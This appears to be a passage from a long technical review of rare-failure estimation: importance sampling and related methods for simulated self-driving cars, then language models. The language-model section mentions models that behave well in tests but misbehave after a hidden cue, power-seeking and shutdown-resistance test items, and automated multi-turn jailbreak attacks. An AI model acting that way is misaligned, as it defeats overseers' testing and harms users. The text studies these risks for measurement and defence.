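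Plain Monte Carlo may even be the better method where it is feasible. Suppose the cross-entropy method adjusts the spread of the proposal as well as its mean, and the drone crashes only in gusts above 4.75. The fitted normal distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so it almost never produces the strongest gusts, and Beh and colleagues' analysis implies that the weighted estimate has infinite variance. The estimate can still be close, because although a sample of 1,000 draws will usually contain no gusts above 5.6, these cause only about 1% of crashes. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may nevertheless converge faster once there are enough runs for both methods to work.

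### Upper bounds from the shape of the failure region

A tester who knows something about the shape of the failure region, the set of situations in which the system fails, can get stronger guarantees. Suppose the inputs have a standard normal distribution, and let a be the most probable failure. If all failures lie on or beyond the plane that passes through a at right angles to the line from the centre of the distribution to a, then a is called a dominating point. A proposal centred on a then gives every failure a weight of at most e^(−|a|²/2), where |a| is the distance of a from the centre. For the drone that crashes only above 4.75, this limit on the weight is about 12 times the crash probability, so a few thousand runs are plenty.

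Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information*, analyse a simple way to find such a point. They scatter runs evenly over a bounded region, pick the most probable failure among them and centre the proposal on it. If this point is d standard deviations from the true dominating point, their upper bound on the mean squared weight rises by a factor of e^(d²), which is about 2.7 for d = 1 and 8,100 for d = 3. The analysis assumes that the failure region is convex, which guarantees a single dominating point. If the region has several separate parts, the proposal needs a component for each dominating point, and missing one can again make the estimate badly wrong.

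The method in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* allows for several dominating points and is designed to give an upper bound on the failure rate. The inputs are measured so that zero is harmless and larger values are more dangerous. The method assumes that increasing any input never turns a failure into a success, a property that Arief, Huang and colleagues call orthogonal monotonicity.

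1. Run the system on a first batch of situations and record which ones fail.
2. For each safe situation, mark as safe everything that is no more extreme in any input.
3. Train a neural network to recognise failures, and adjust its threshold until everything it labels safe lies within the area marked in step 2. Its danger zone then contains every failure.
4. Find all the dominating points of the danger zone by solving a series of optimisation problems.
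5. Draw a new sample from a mixture of normal distributions centred on these points, and calculate the weighted probability of the whole danger zone.

A badly trained network makes the danger zone too large, which raises the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The guarantee still allows for a small sampling error, and it depends entirely on the monotonicity assumption. That assumption can fail when danger doesn't keep rising with a pedestrian's walking speed, since a very fast pedestrian may have crossed the road before the car arrives. If the car hits only pedestrians of medium speed, step 2 can mark real failures as safe.

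Deep Importance Sampling gives up the guarantee in order to get closer to the true rate. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues use the network only to build the proposal, then count the failures that actually occur. They assume that the first batch is representative and that the network has learned the failure region well.

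The study tested both methods on a traffic sign classifier, with random noise added to each of the 1,024 pixels. At the lower noise level, the classifier failed a few times in a million. Deep Importance Sampling reached a relative error of 10% with about 419,000 runs, compared with 18.2 million for plain Monte Carlo, and the two estimates differed by 2%. The upper-bound method needed only 118,000 runs, but its result was 14 times too high. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), an extended version of the study, attributes this overestimate to the number of inputs, since more inputs make it harder to explore the edge of the failure region with the first batch. It reduces the problem by collecting that batch in several rounds.

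Even the upper-bound method lost its guarantee in the traffic sign test, because Arief, Cen and colleagues stopped after finding 100 dominating points, which took 72 hours, and the network's danger zone had many more. The best evidence for their estimate is that it agreed with the plain Monte Carlo estimate.

### What survives when the system is a black box

A tester can run a black-box system and see whether it fails, but can't analyse it. Computing the weights between two scenario programs doesn't require analysing the system, so the estimate can still be unbiased under the conditions given earlier. Markov's inequality then implies, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is at least one twentieth of the estimate.

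Dietrich and colleagues' upper bound also holds, because it requires only capped weights and independent runs. In one of their tests, a simulated quadrotor had to stay within a set height range. Their learned failure region missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because part of the sample came from the target distribution. With a million runs, their upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The reference failure rate was 1.37%.

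For very rare failures, such a bound can't be tighter than the one from the rule of three. Any proposal that differs from the target draws some situations less often than they would occur. If failures with a total probability of 3/n are among these situations, n runs have at least a 5% chance of missing them all. Without an assumption about where the system fails, a tester can't guarantee a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence, whichever proposal they choose. To certify a rate below one in a million, they need about 3 million runs, or a reason to believe that the situations the proposal undersamples are safe.

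## Failure rates estimated for simulated driving systems

Researchers first combined these parts to test self-driving cars. A traffic model fitted to recordings supplies the target distribution, a simulator runs the whole driving system, and an adaptive algorithm searches for a good proposal distribution. The estimates have mostly been close to those from plain Monte Carlo in the same simulator. It is much less clear how well they match crash rates on real roads, because that also depends on how realistic the traffic model and simulator are.

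### A stretch of California highway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with five background cars around the car under test. They based the background cars' behaviour on government video of traffic on that road. One neural network learned to drive while a second learned to distinguish its driving from the recordings. Training rewarded the first network for manoeuvres that the second classified as real.

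The researchers repeated this training to get several driver networks, then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in the networks' last layer. Each simulation run draws one set of these numbers, which controls all five background cars. The spread of the distribution therefore comes from differences between trained networks and may not match how often reckless drivers appear on Interstate 80.

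The researchers chose the rest of the target distribution themselves. All six cars start within the same 40 metres of road, at speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second.

The danger score was the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. A run counted as a failure if the shortest time fell below a threshold. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time from the centre of the car under test. If the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre and the car closes on another at 10 metres per second, the time is still 0.21 seconds when they touch. With a threshold of 0.14 seconds, that crash would not count as a failure, but many sideswipes would.

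They tested two driving systems, one that relied mainly on lidar (laser distance measurements) and one that also used camera images. For each, the cross-entropy method found a proposal distribution in which other cars boxed in the car under test and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo. The table compares the two methods' estimates per million runs, with standard errors.

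| System and threshold | Weighted estimate | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 s | 20 ± 9 | 12 ± 3 |
| Lidar, 0.15 s | 66 ± 15 | 81 ± 8 |
| Lidar, 0.19 s | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,330 ± 32 |
| Lidar, 0.20 s | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Camera, 0.22 s | 59 ± 18 | 113 ± 46 |
| Camera, 0.23 s | 130 ± 29 | 206 ± 62 |
| Camera, 0.24 s | 190 ± 31 | 432 ± 90 |
| Camera, 0.25 s | 452 ± 135 | 675 ± 113 |

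The plain estimates come from 1.3 million runs for the lidar system and 50,000 for the camera system. The weighted estimate is lower than the plain one in seven of the eight rows, and in two of them the gap is about 2.5 times its standard error. The rows for each system overlap, since a run that falls below 0.14 seconds also falls below 0.15, so this is weaker evidence than it would be if the rows were independent. But a proposal that rarely samples some kinds of failure would tend to produce this pattern.

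The speed-up also leaves out the runs needed to find the proposal. For the lidar system, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, followed by a final sample of 100,000. Plain Monte Carlo with the same 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million at 0.14 seconds, half that of the weighted estimate. The camera system's search took only 20,000 runs, so most of the gain at the lowest threshold remains after counting them.

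### One failure per 1,250 miles

A year later, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied the approach to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI. OpenPilot had by then covered more than 10 million miles on public highways. The researchers ran it in CARLA on a 1 km stretch of road, again with five background cars controlled by the Interstate 80 model. Each run lasted up to 10 seconds and counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

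They first used adaptive multilevel splitting to find failures. They then trained a normalising flow, a neural network whose probability density can be calculated exactly, to generate similar situations, and used it as the proposal distribution for a weighted estimate. For rare events, the estimate's variance was about a hundredth of plain Monte Carlo's. This comparison was fairer than the 2018 comparison because plain Monte Carlo got as many runs as the search and the final sample combined.

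The failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 runs. At roughly 20 metres per second, a car covers 200 metres in a 10-second run, so this is about one failure every 2,000 km (1,250 miles). The researchers also did 160,000 plain runs to get a reference value. At that rate, these would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value has a relative error of about 25%.

The conversion to miles assumes that real driving is like a long series of these 10-second runs, each with five other cars nearby and newly drawn weather. The weather distribution puts rain in about 42% of runs. Rain and low sun caused the main groups of failures, so the failure rate per mile depends heavily on how common they are. For example, if two thirds of the failures happened in rain and it rained in only 10% of real driving, the same results would imply one failure per 1,850 miles.

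The failure event includes near misses, so the figure is not a crash rate either. The simulated car had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used, and no human driver to take over. Norden and colleagues could compare their result only with rates of disengagement, which is when a safety driver takes control. Waymo had reported one disengagement per 11,000 miles and Nuro one per 1,000, but companies defined the term differently. The OpenPilot figure is for software from 2019, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

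One of the failures also exposed a problem that testing the vision system and the planning software separately would not have revealed. Low sun blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to its estimate of where the car ahead was. The planning software didn't allow enough for this uncertainty, so the simulated car accelerated into the one ahead.

### Background cars that interfere at critical moments

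Both studies changed only the values the simulator draws before a run. To make a particular driver cut in at the worst moment, the proposal distribution has to change behaviour during the run, and the run's weight then becomes a product over many steps. According to *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, the resulting variance has limited many methods to short scenes with few road users.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* tests a simulated car at a crosswalk with a single pedestrian. At each of 100 steps, the proposal distribution changed how the pedestrian moved and where the car perceived the pedestrian to be. In 10 million runs without importance sampling, the failure rate was 5.9 in 100,000. Compared with that rate, the state-dependent estimates were 2% too low on average, and those from the cross-entropy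 method were 22% too low.

For heavier traffic, Feng, Sun and colleagues kept most of the ratios at 1 (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Their background cars follow a model of natural driving, except that selected cars sometimes make a dangerous manoeuvre at a critical moment. A neural network learns how likely that manoeuvre should be. In the basic highway test, less than 1% of time steps were critical.

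The network's training reward is zero for a run without a crash and −W·W_b for a run with one. W is the run's importance weight under the proposal being trained, and W_b is its weight under a fixed proposal that generates the training runs. The average reward over those runs is the negative of the mean squared weight of crashes under the proposal being trained, so maximising the reward minimises the variance of the estimate. When Feng and colleagues instead generated the training runs with the proposal being trained, crashes became more frequent but the final test underestimated the crash rate.

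With the fixed proposal, the weighted estimates agreed with plain Monte Carlo. In 234 million plain runs of 400 metres on a two-lane highway, the car crashed about 37 times, a rate of 1.58 per 10 million runs. In the trained environment, it crashed in 0.32% of 3.15 million runs, and weighting reduced this to a matching rate. The method needed about 91,000 runs on average to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, compared with 190 million for plain Monte Carlo. These counts exclude training, although the same trained environment worked almost as well for a second driving system.

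The researchers then tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks. The surrounding traffic was virtual, so the car didn't have to detect any real vehicles. Its estimated crash rate reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. The researchers calculated that plain Monte Carlo would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively, which implies crash rates of a little over one in a million.

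Nobody can run 25 million laps of a track to check those estimates. With only 156 tests, an estimate near one in a million depends almost entirely on the proposal covering the ways the car fails. The method searches for dangerous behaviour by nearby cars. If the car under test sometimes brakes for no reason on an empty road, the proposal doesn't make that failure more frequent, and 156 tests would almost certainly miss it.

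In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite research in which over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened in ordinary situations, without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They propose that independent assessors test cars using both weighted sampling in simulated traffic and a separate check of basic skills, such as reacting to a car that cuts in. The skills check requires the car to pass every test case and doesn't estimate a crash rate. Its test cases are spread across each scenario, more densely where the risk is higher.

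### Errors in the traffic model

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the average equals the crash rate in their model of natural traffic. If the model represents a rare behaviour incorrectly, the estimate converges on the wrong rate.

Imagine a car that crashes in one of every 50 sharp cut-ins, and for other reasons once every 2 million miles. If other drivers cut in sharply once every 10,000 miles, its crash rate is

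(1/10,000) × (1/50) + 1/2,000,000 = 2.5 per million miles

A traffic model that produces a quarter as many sharp cut-ins as real traffic gives a failure rate of 1 per million miles. One that produces none gives 0.5, a fifth of the true rate of 2.5. The importance weights can't correct this error because they are calculated from the model's own probabilities.

The model's makers need enough data to estimate how often sharp cut-ins occur. In 20,000 miles of recordings, they would expect to see two and would have a 14% chance of seeing none. Measuring the frequency to within 10% takes about 100 cut-ins, or a million miles of recordings. Observing 100 crashes would take 40 million miles of test driving, so simulation saves a lot of driving if it correctly reproduces the car's response to a cut-in.

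*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested how well a learned traffic model predicts crashes between human drivers. The researchers simulated five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England, for five hours each. The model had learned from more than 1,000 hours of traffic in 19 countries, and the researchers didn't adjust it to these junctions. Police had recorded between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year at each junction.

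The model produced 27 crashes in five hours at one junction, equivalent to 47,304 a year, and one at another, equivalent to 1,752 a year. It produced none at the other three, but five hours without a crash is consistent with a rate of up to about 5,000 a year. The researchers suggest that the model had too few crashes in its training data to learn how people cause them. If a tester used such a model as the target distribution, importance sampling would give a more precise estimate of the model's unrealistic crash rate.

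Near misses gave much better predictions. Liu, Prato and Markkula fitted a curve to the shortest times to collision and extended it to zero, which represents a crash. The prediction for each of the five junctions fell within the 95% confidence interval for its real crash rate, but the intervals were wide because police had recorded only one to eight crashes per junction in three years. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals.

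The extrapolation was also sensitive to how the simulated hours were combined. The researchers got these predictions by fitting a curve to each hour separately and averaging the results. When they combined the five hours before fitting the curve, the prediction for one junction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, and only three of the five predictions stayed within their intervals.

A traffic model can be more accurate on a road with detailed crash records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports a simulated rate of 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km at a single roundabout, where the real rate was 1.21. The simulated crashes also closely matched five years of police reports in type and severity. That roundabout has about a hundred times as many crashes per mile as the US average that Feng and colleagues cite, so a good match there is weak evidence of the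 model's accuracy on other roads.

The crash mix can also depend on the recordings a simulator starts from. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a generator that closely reproduces the real mix of crash types but produces extra lane-change conflicts, because its source recordings contain many cars in adjacent lanes. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead select test cases from a very large study of everyday driving, aiming for a representative set that also covers high-risk cases. These tests are based on real situations, but only those the study recorded.

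Liu, Wang and colleagues add human error to their traffic model. At each time step, a background driver has some probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. To match crash statistics, they multiply the probability of each kind of error i by a factor Iᵢ, chosen to minimise

Σₖ | Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ − Rₖ |

where Rₖ is the real frequency of crash type k and Aₖᵢ is the part of its simulated frequency that error i causes. The formula assumes that doubling an error doubles the crashes it causes. This is only roughly true, so they limit each factor to between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again and repeat the adjustment.

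The crash totals can match even when the frequencies of individual errors are wrong. Suppose some rear-end crashes happen because the driver behind is distracted and others because that driver follows too closely. Different combinations of the two errors can produce the same total among human drivers. But a self-driving car that brakes early and gently may avoid most of the crashes caused by close following and few of those caused by distraction, so its crash rate depends on how common each error is.

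### From the simulator to a test track

Even with a perfect traffic model, the simulated car may behave differently from the real one. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measured this gap by replaying simulated tests on a track in California. A car running Apollo turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated in the road, then walked on. A Scenic program drew three values uniformly: when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.

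Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
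| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The simulator was useful for finding dangerous cases, since plain sampling from the program would have produced one only about every 50 tries. Each track run took 10 to 15 minutes, after eight people had spent half a day setting up.

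These shares don't provide a correction factor for the failure rate. If they applied to all the simulated cases, the failure rate on the track would be

0.02 × 0.625 + 0.98 × 0.067 = 7.8%

or about four times the simulated rate, and more than four fifths of the failures would come from cases that the simulator had classified as safe. That is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately chose three of the five safe cases for being close to unsafe ones. But five safe runs of the clearly safe cases are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. For a simulated rate of one in a million, the problem is far worse. If just one in 10,000 supposedly safe situations led to a failure in reality, the true rate would be about a hundred times the simulated one.

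Individual runs also differed a lot. In one case, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian was 4.8 metres in simulation and anywhere from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five track runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To reduce this effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again using values measured on the track. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds on average, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

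### Simulated rates and crashes on public roads

None of these studies compares a weighted failure rate for a self-driving car with the same car's crash record on public roads. O'Kelly, Norden, Feng and their colleagues compared their estimates with unweighted runs in the same simulated traffic, so the agreement they report tests only the sampling. The Leeds study used real crashes, but these were between human drivers, and the study didn't use importance weights. At most, it supports using simulated near misses to predict the order of magnitude of a crash rate.

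Developers are in the best position to make the missing comparison between predicted and real crash rates. Waymo, Cruise and Aurora have all published accounts of how they assess safety, but Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the details of the tests are largely inaccessible to outsiders. A company could publish a predicted crash rate for a new city before starting a service there and then count the crashes. At the human average of 1.9 crashes per million miles, measuring the real rate to within about 10% would take about 53 million miles, which a large commercial fleet could cover but a single test vehicle could not.

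Until someone publishes such a comparison, simulated rates are more useful for comparing two versions of the same software. If the traffic model produces twice as many dangerous situations of every kind as real traffic, both versions' rates double and their ratio stays the same. Comparing versions can still mislead if the model leaves out a situation that only one version handles badly. In the cut-in example, a model without sharp cut-ins would produce the same crash rate for a version that crashes in one of every 50 sharp cut-ins and an otherwise identical version that never crashes in them.

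## Rare failures across a distribution of prompts

For a language model, the situation x is the prompt. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the only randomness is in which prompt it receives, and a distribution over prompts serves as the scenario program. Importance sampling then works as it does for simulated cars, as long as the tester can calculate the probability of each prompt. This is easy when a simple program generates the prompts but very hard when people write them.

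### Prompts with known probabilities

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines eight prompt distributions that draw each token independently. One produces hexadecimal characters, another samples English words by their frequency, and a third begins with text about a man or woman screaming and continues with random capital letters and punctuation. The prompts are mostly gibberish, but the probability of each one is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

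The study tested three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before it produces the next token. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt always gave the same output. They counted it as a failure when the model produced a particular target token. To find rare targets, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution, then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed about 65,000 runs, too few for plain Monte Carlo sampling to produce most targets even once.

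Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The simpler one keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. At position i in the prompt, the proposal is

sᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ tᵢ(xᵢ) · e^(gᵢ(xᵢ)/T)

where tᵢ is the token's probability under the target distribution, gᵢ measures how much the token tends to raise the target's logit, and the constant T controls how strongly the proposal favours helpful tokens. The method calculates gᵢ from the gradient of the logit, averaged over prompts from the current proposal. It therefore works in batches, updating the proposal after each one and averaging the weighted results of all of them.

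The other importance-sampling method can also account for combinations of tokens, such as when the model outputs the target only if the last two tokens match. Its proposal is proportional to t(x) · e^(ℓ(x)/T), where ℓ(x) is the target's logit for the whole prompt. This distribution can't be sampled directly, so the method takes a random walk through prompts, replacing one token at a time. It chooses promising replacements with a technique adapted from a search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The proposal's normalising constant is unknown, and estimating it from the same samples amounts to self-normalising the weights. Hesterberg's experiment showed that this can cause very large errors for rare events, but Wu and Hilton found that most of the error in their method came from other steps.

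### Estimating without finding a failure

Both importance-sampling methods return zero if they never find a prompt that produces the target. The other two methods don't need to find one, because they extrapolate from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The simpler of these two records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit, roughly fits a normal distribution to this gap, and calculates the chance that the gap closes.

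The second, called quadratic logit decomposition, recombines activations from different prompts:

1. Run n random prompts and record the activations from which the model calculates its logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Split each activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. The direction points to the nearest activation that would produce the target.
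4. Combine every first part with every remainder, and report the share of the n² combinations that would produce the target.

With 65,000 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but even uncorrelated parts can tend to be extreme together. Suppose the target requires extreme values of both parts, and each extreme occurs in one prompt in 10,000. The method would estimate a rate of one in 100 million, but if the extremes always coincide, the true rate is one in 10,000.

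To score an estimate p̂ of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, the researchers first replaced each estimate p̂ with a·p̂^c + b, choosing the constants a, b and c for each method and distribution to minimise the loss. They scored each token using constants fitted to the other tokens. The table shows the average losses.

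| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size. The random walk had the largest advantage on the four-layer model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But even the random walk's loss of 1.48 is equivalent to an estimate that is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high.

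Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which still prefers activation methods in the long run. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given code is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. But the probability of any code is easy to estimate if we treat the output as random.

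ARC also wants to train models to reduce the estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this means finding prompts that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do. An activation method could provide a training signal even when nobody can find such a prompt. This would matter most for a model that behaves well in tests and misbehaves only after it detects a certain cue. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that waits until it detects that the year is 2032.

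The main objection is that the experiment favoured importance sampling over quadratic logit decomposition. In the online exchange *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a researcher involved in ARC's work called the paper a negative result for ARC's agenda, though not a conclusive one. More computation wouldn't have changed the outcome, because quadratic logit decomposition stopped improving before it caught up, even with many more samples. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption.

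It may also be impossible to correct that assumption by studying the model alone. How often two rare features occur in the same prompt depends on the people who write prompts, and the model may contain no information about it. A model could also fail only when it receives a signal that no test distribution makes likely. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, gave the example of the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would then be close to zero.

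### What an estimate of zero should cost

The fitted constants in that experiment helped the methods that returned zeros. The constant b, chosen using the true probabilities, turns every zero into a positive number, so a method that always returned zero would score as well as the best constant guess. In practice, a tester who gets a zero doesn't know the true probabilities and can't correct it this way.

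Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that needs no such correction:

p^(α−2) · ∫ (u − p)(u + ε)^(−α) du, from u = p to u = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Ignoring ε, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. With α = 1.5, the loss is about 3.0 in both cases.

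They also introduce a new method, essentially subset simulation on activations. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to about 65,000 recorded activations, starts with a population of 2,000, and at each level keeps the 40% closest to producing the target.

Scored without fitted constants, importance sampling dropped from first place to last. These are the average losses for the four-layer model:

| Method | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
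|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 707 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 380 | 279,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 47 | 857 |
| Subset simulation on activations | 28 | 4,547 |

For α = 1.5, the new method also had the lowest loss on the one-layer model and did about as well as quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. For α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition had the lowest loss at all three sizes, because it tends to overestimate and this loss penalizes underestimates more.

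How far importance sampling falls behind depends heavily on ε. With the ε used for α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion, but about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000. A few estimates of zero for the more common targets can therefore dominate the average loss. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, importance sampling's losses fell steeply as ε grew, while the comparison between the two activation methods hardly changed.

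Two other differences put importance sampling at a disadvantage. Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the original code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results, and their new method took three to seven times as long per target as importance sampling. The reference probabilities are also uncertain. A target with a probability of one in a billion came up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference probability has a relative error of about 48%. Without the targets that came up fewer than 20 times, the new method no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition at α = 1.5.

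The new method's accuracy also depends on the distribution fitted to the activations. In a check on 12 hexadecimal targets, the heavy-tailed distribution gave one estimate that was at least a thousand times too low, while a normal distribution gave 11. A tester who gets an estimate of zero knows that the search found nothing, but an estimate from a badly fitted tail can look reasonable.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

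If a chatbot's answers are partly random, a prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a failure probability, q(x), of one in a million. Jones and colleagues use such small probabilities to forecast the highest q(x) among many more prompts than they test.

Let Q(n) be the level that q(x) reaches for one prompt in n. The method converts each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), and relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. If the scores have one common type of tail, called Gumbel, then for large ψ

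ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative. Setting the probability on the left to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score reached by one prompt in n:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting back to probabilities gives

−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies the exponent by 0.75, from −8 to −6. The formula applies the same factor for each further tenfold increase, so the forecast failure probability is 10^(−4.5), or about 3 in 100,000, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 4 in 10,000 for the worst of 100,000.

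For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to obtain instructions for making it. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts, the researchers forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The extreme-value method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases.

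Another test used prompts that instructed the model to act as an assistant for various jobs. The model failed if it chose to seek power or resist being shut down when answering a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest failure probability were off by only 0.05 on average.

The worst prompt's failure probability is not the failure rate, but Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer:

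1 − (1 − q(x₁)) × (1 − q(x₂)) × … × (1 − q(xₙ))

The probability of at least one failure in a random set of n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate, so a tester could calculate p from that probability. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. Forecasting a day of ChatGPT's traffic from 1,000 test prompts would mean covering more than a million times as many. The method also can't predict failures like those of chatbot A from the first section, which always fails on one message in a million and never on any other. Every test prompt would almost certainly have a failure probability of exactly zero, so there would be no tail to extrapolate.

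The method doesn't require knowing any prompt's probability, but it assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting test prompts from past usage or a small beta test, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

### A given share of attackers

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, make an explicit assumption about who is using the model. They ask how often a chatbot gives an unsafe answer per turn of conversation if a fraction η of its users are attackers. Their formula for turn k is

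P(unsafe answer at turn k) ≈ η × P(unsafe answer at turn k | attack)

One language model attacked another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, over 20 turns for each of 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful. A third model, Llama Guard, graded the answers. Depending on the turn, 5% to 25% of the attacks succeeded, so if one user in 1,000 is an attacker, successful attacks would occur for 5 to 25 of every 100,000 users.

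SCARCE estimates this rate with subset simulation. Its danger score comes from the grader's activations, projected onto the direction in which they vary most. A high score isn't the same as an unsafe answer, so the method estimates the probability of a high score and corrects it:

P(unsafe) = P(high score) × P(unsafe | high score) / P(high score | unsafe)

The two conditional probabilities come from answers the grader has already labelled. Across five turns and values of η from 0.1% to 10%, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. For a different style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the correction with labelled examples of the new attacks, and the error fell to 2.9%.

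This shows that the score and its correction can reproduce a known rate, but that rate was easy to measure. If 10% of attacks succeed, plain Monte Carlo needs only about 900 attacks to estimate the success rate with a relative error of 10%, and the tester can then multiply the result by η. The reference rates came from this kind of calculation. The overall rate is low only because η is low, and the tester has to supply η. Wang and colleagues describe their formula as a rescaling and leave modelling real users' behaviour to future work.

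The formula also assumes that other users get almost no unsafe answers. With one attacker per 1,000 users and a success rate of 10%, attackers cause unsafe answers at a rate of one in 10,000. If ordinary users also got an unsafe answer once in 10,000 turns, the true rate would be twice the estimate. Ignoring these failures is the same mistake as assuming that ordinary scenes never fail.

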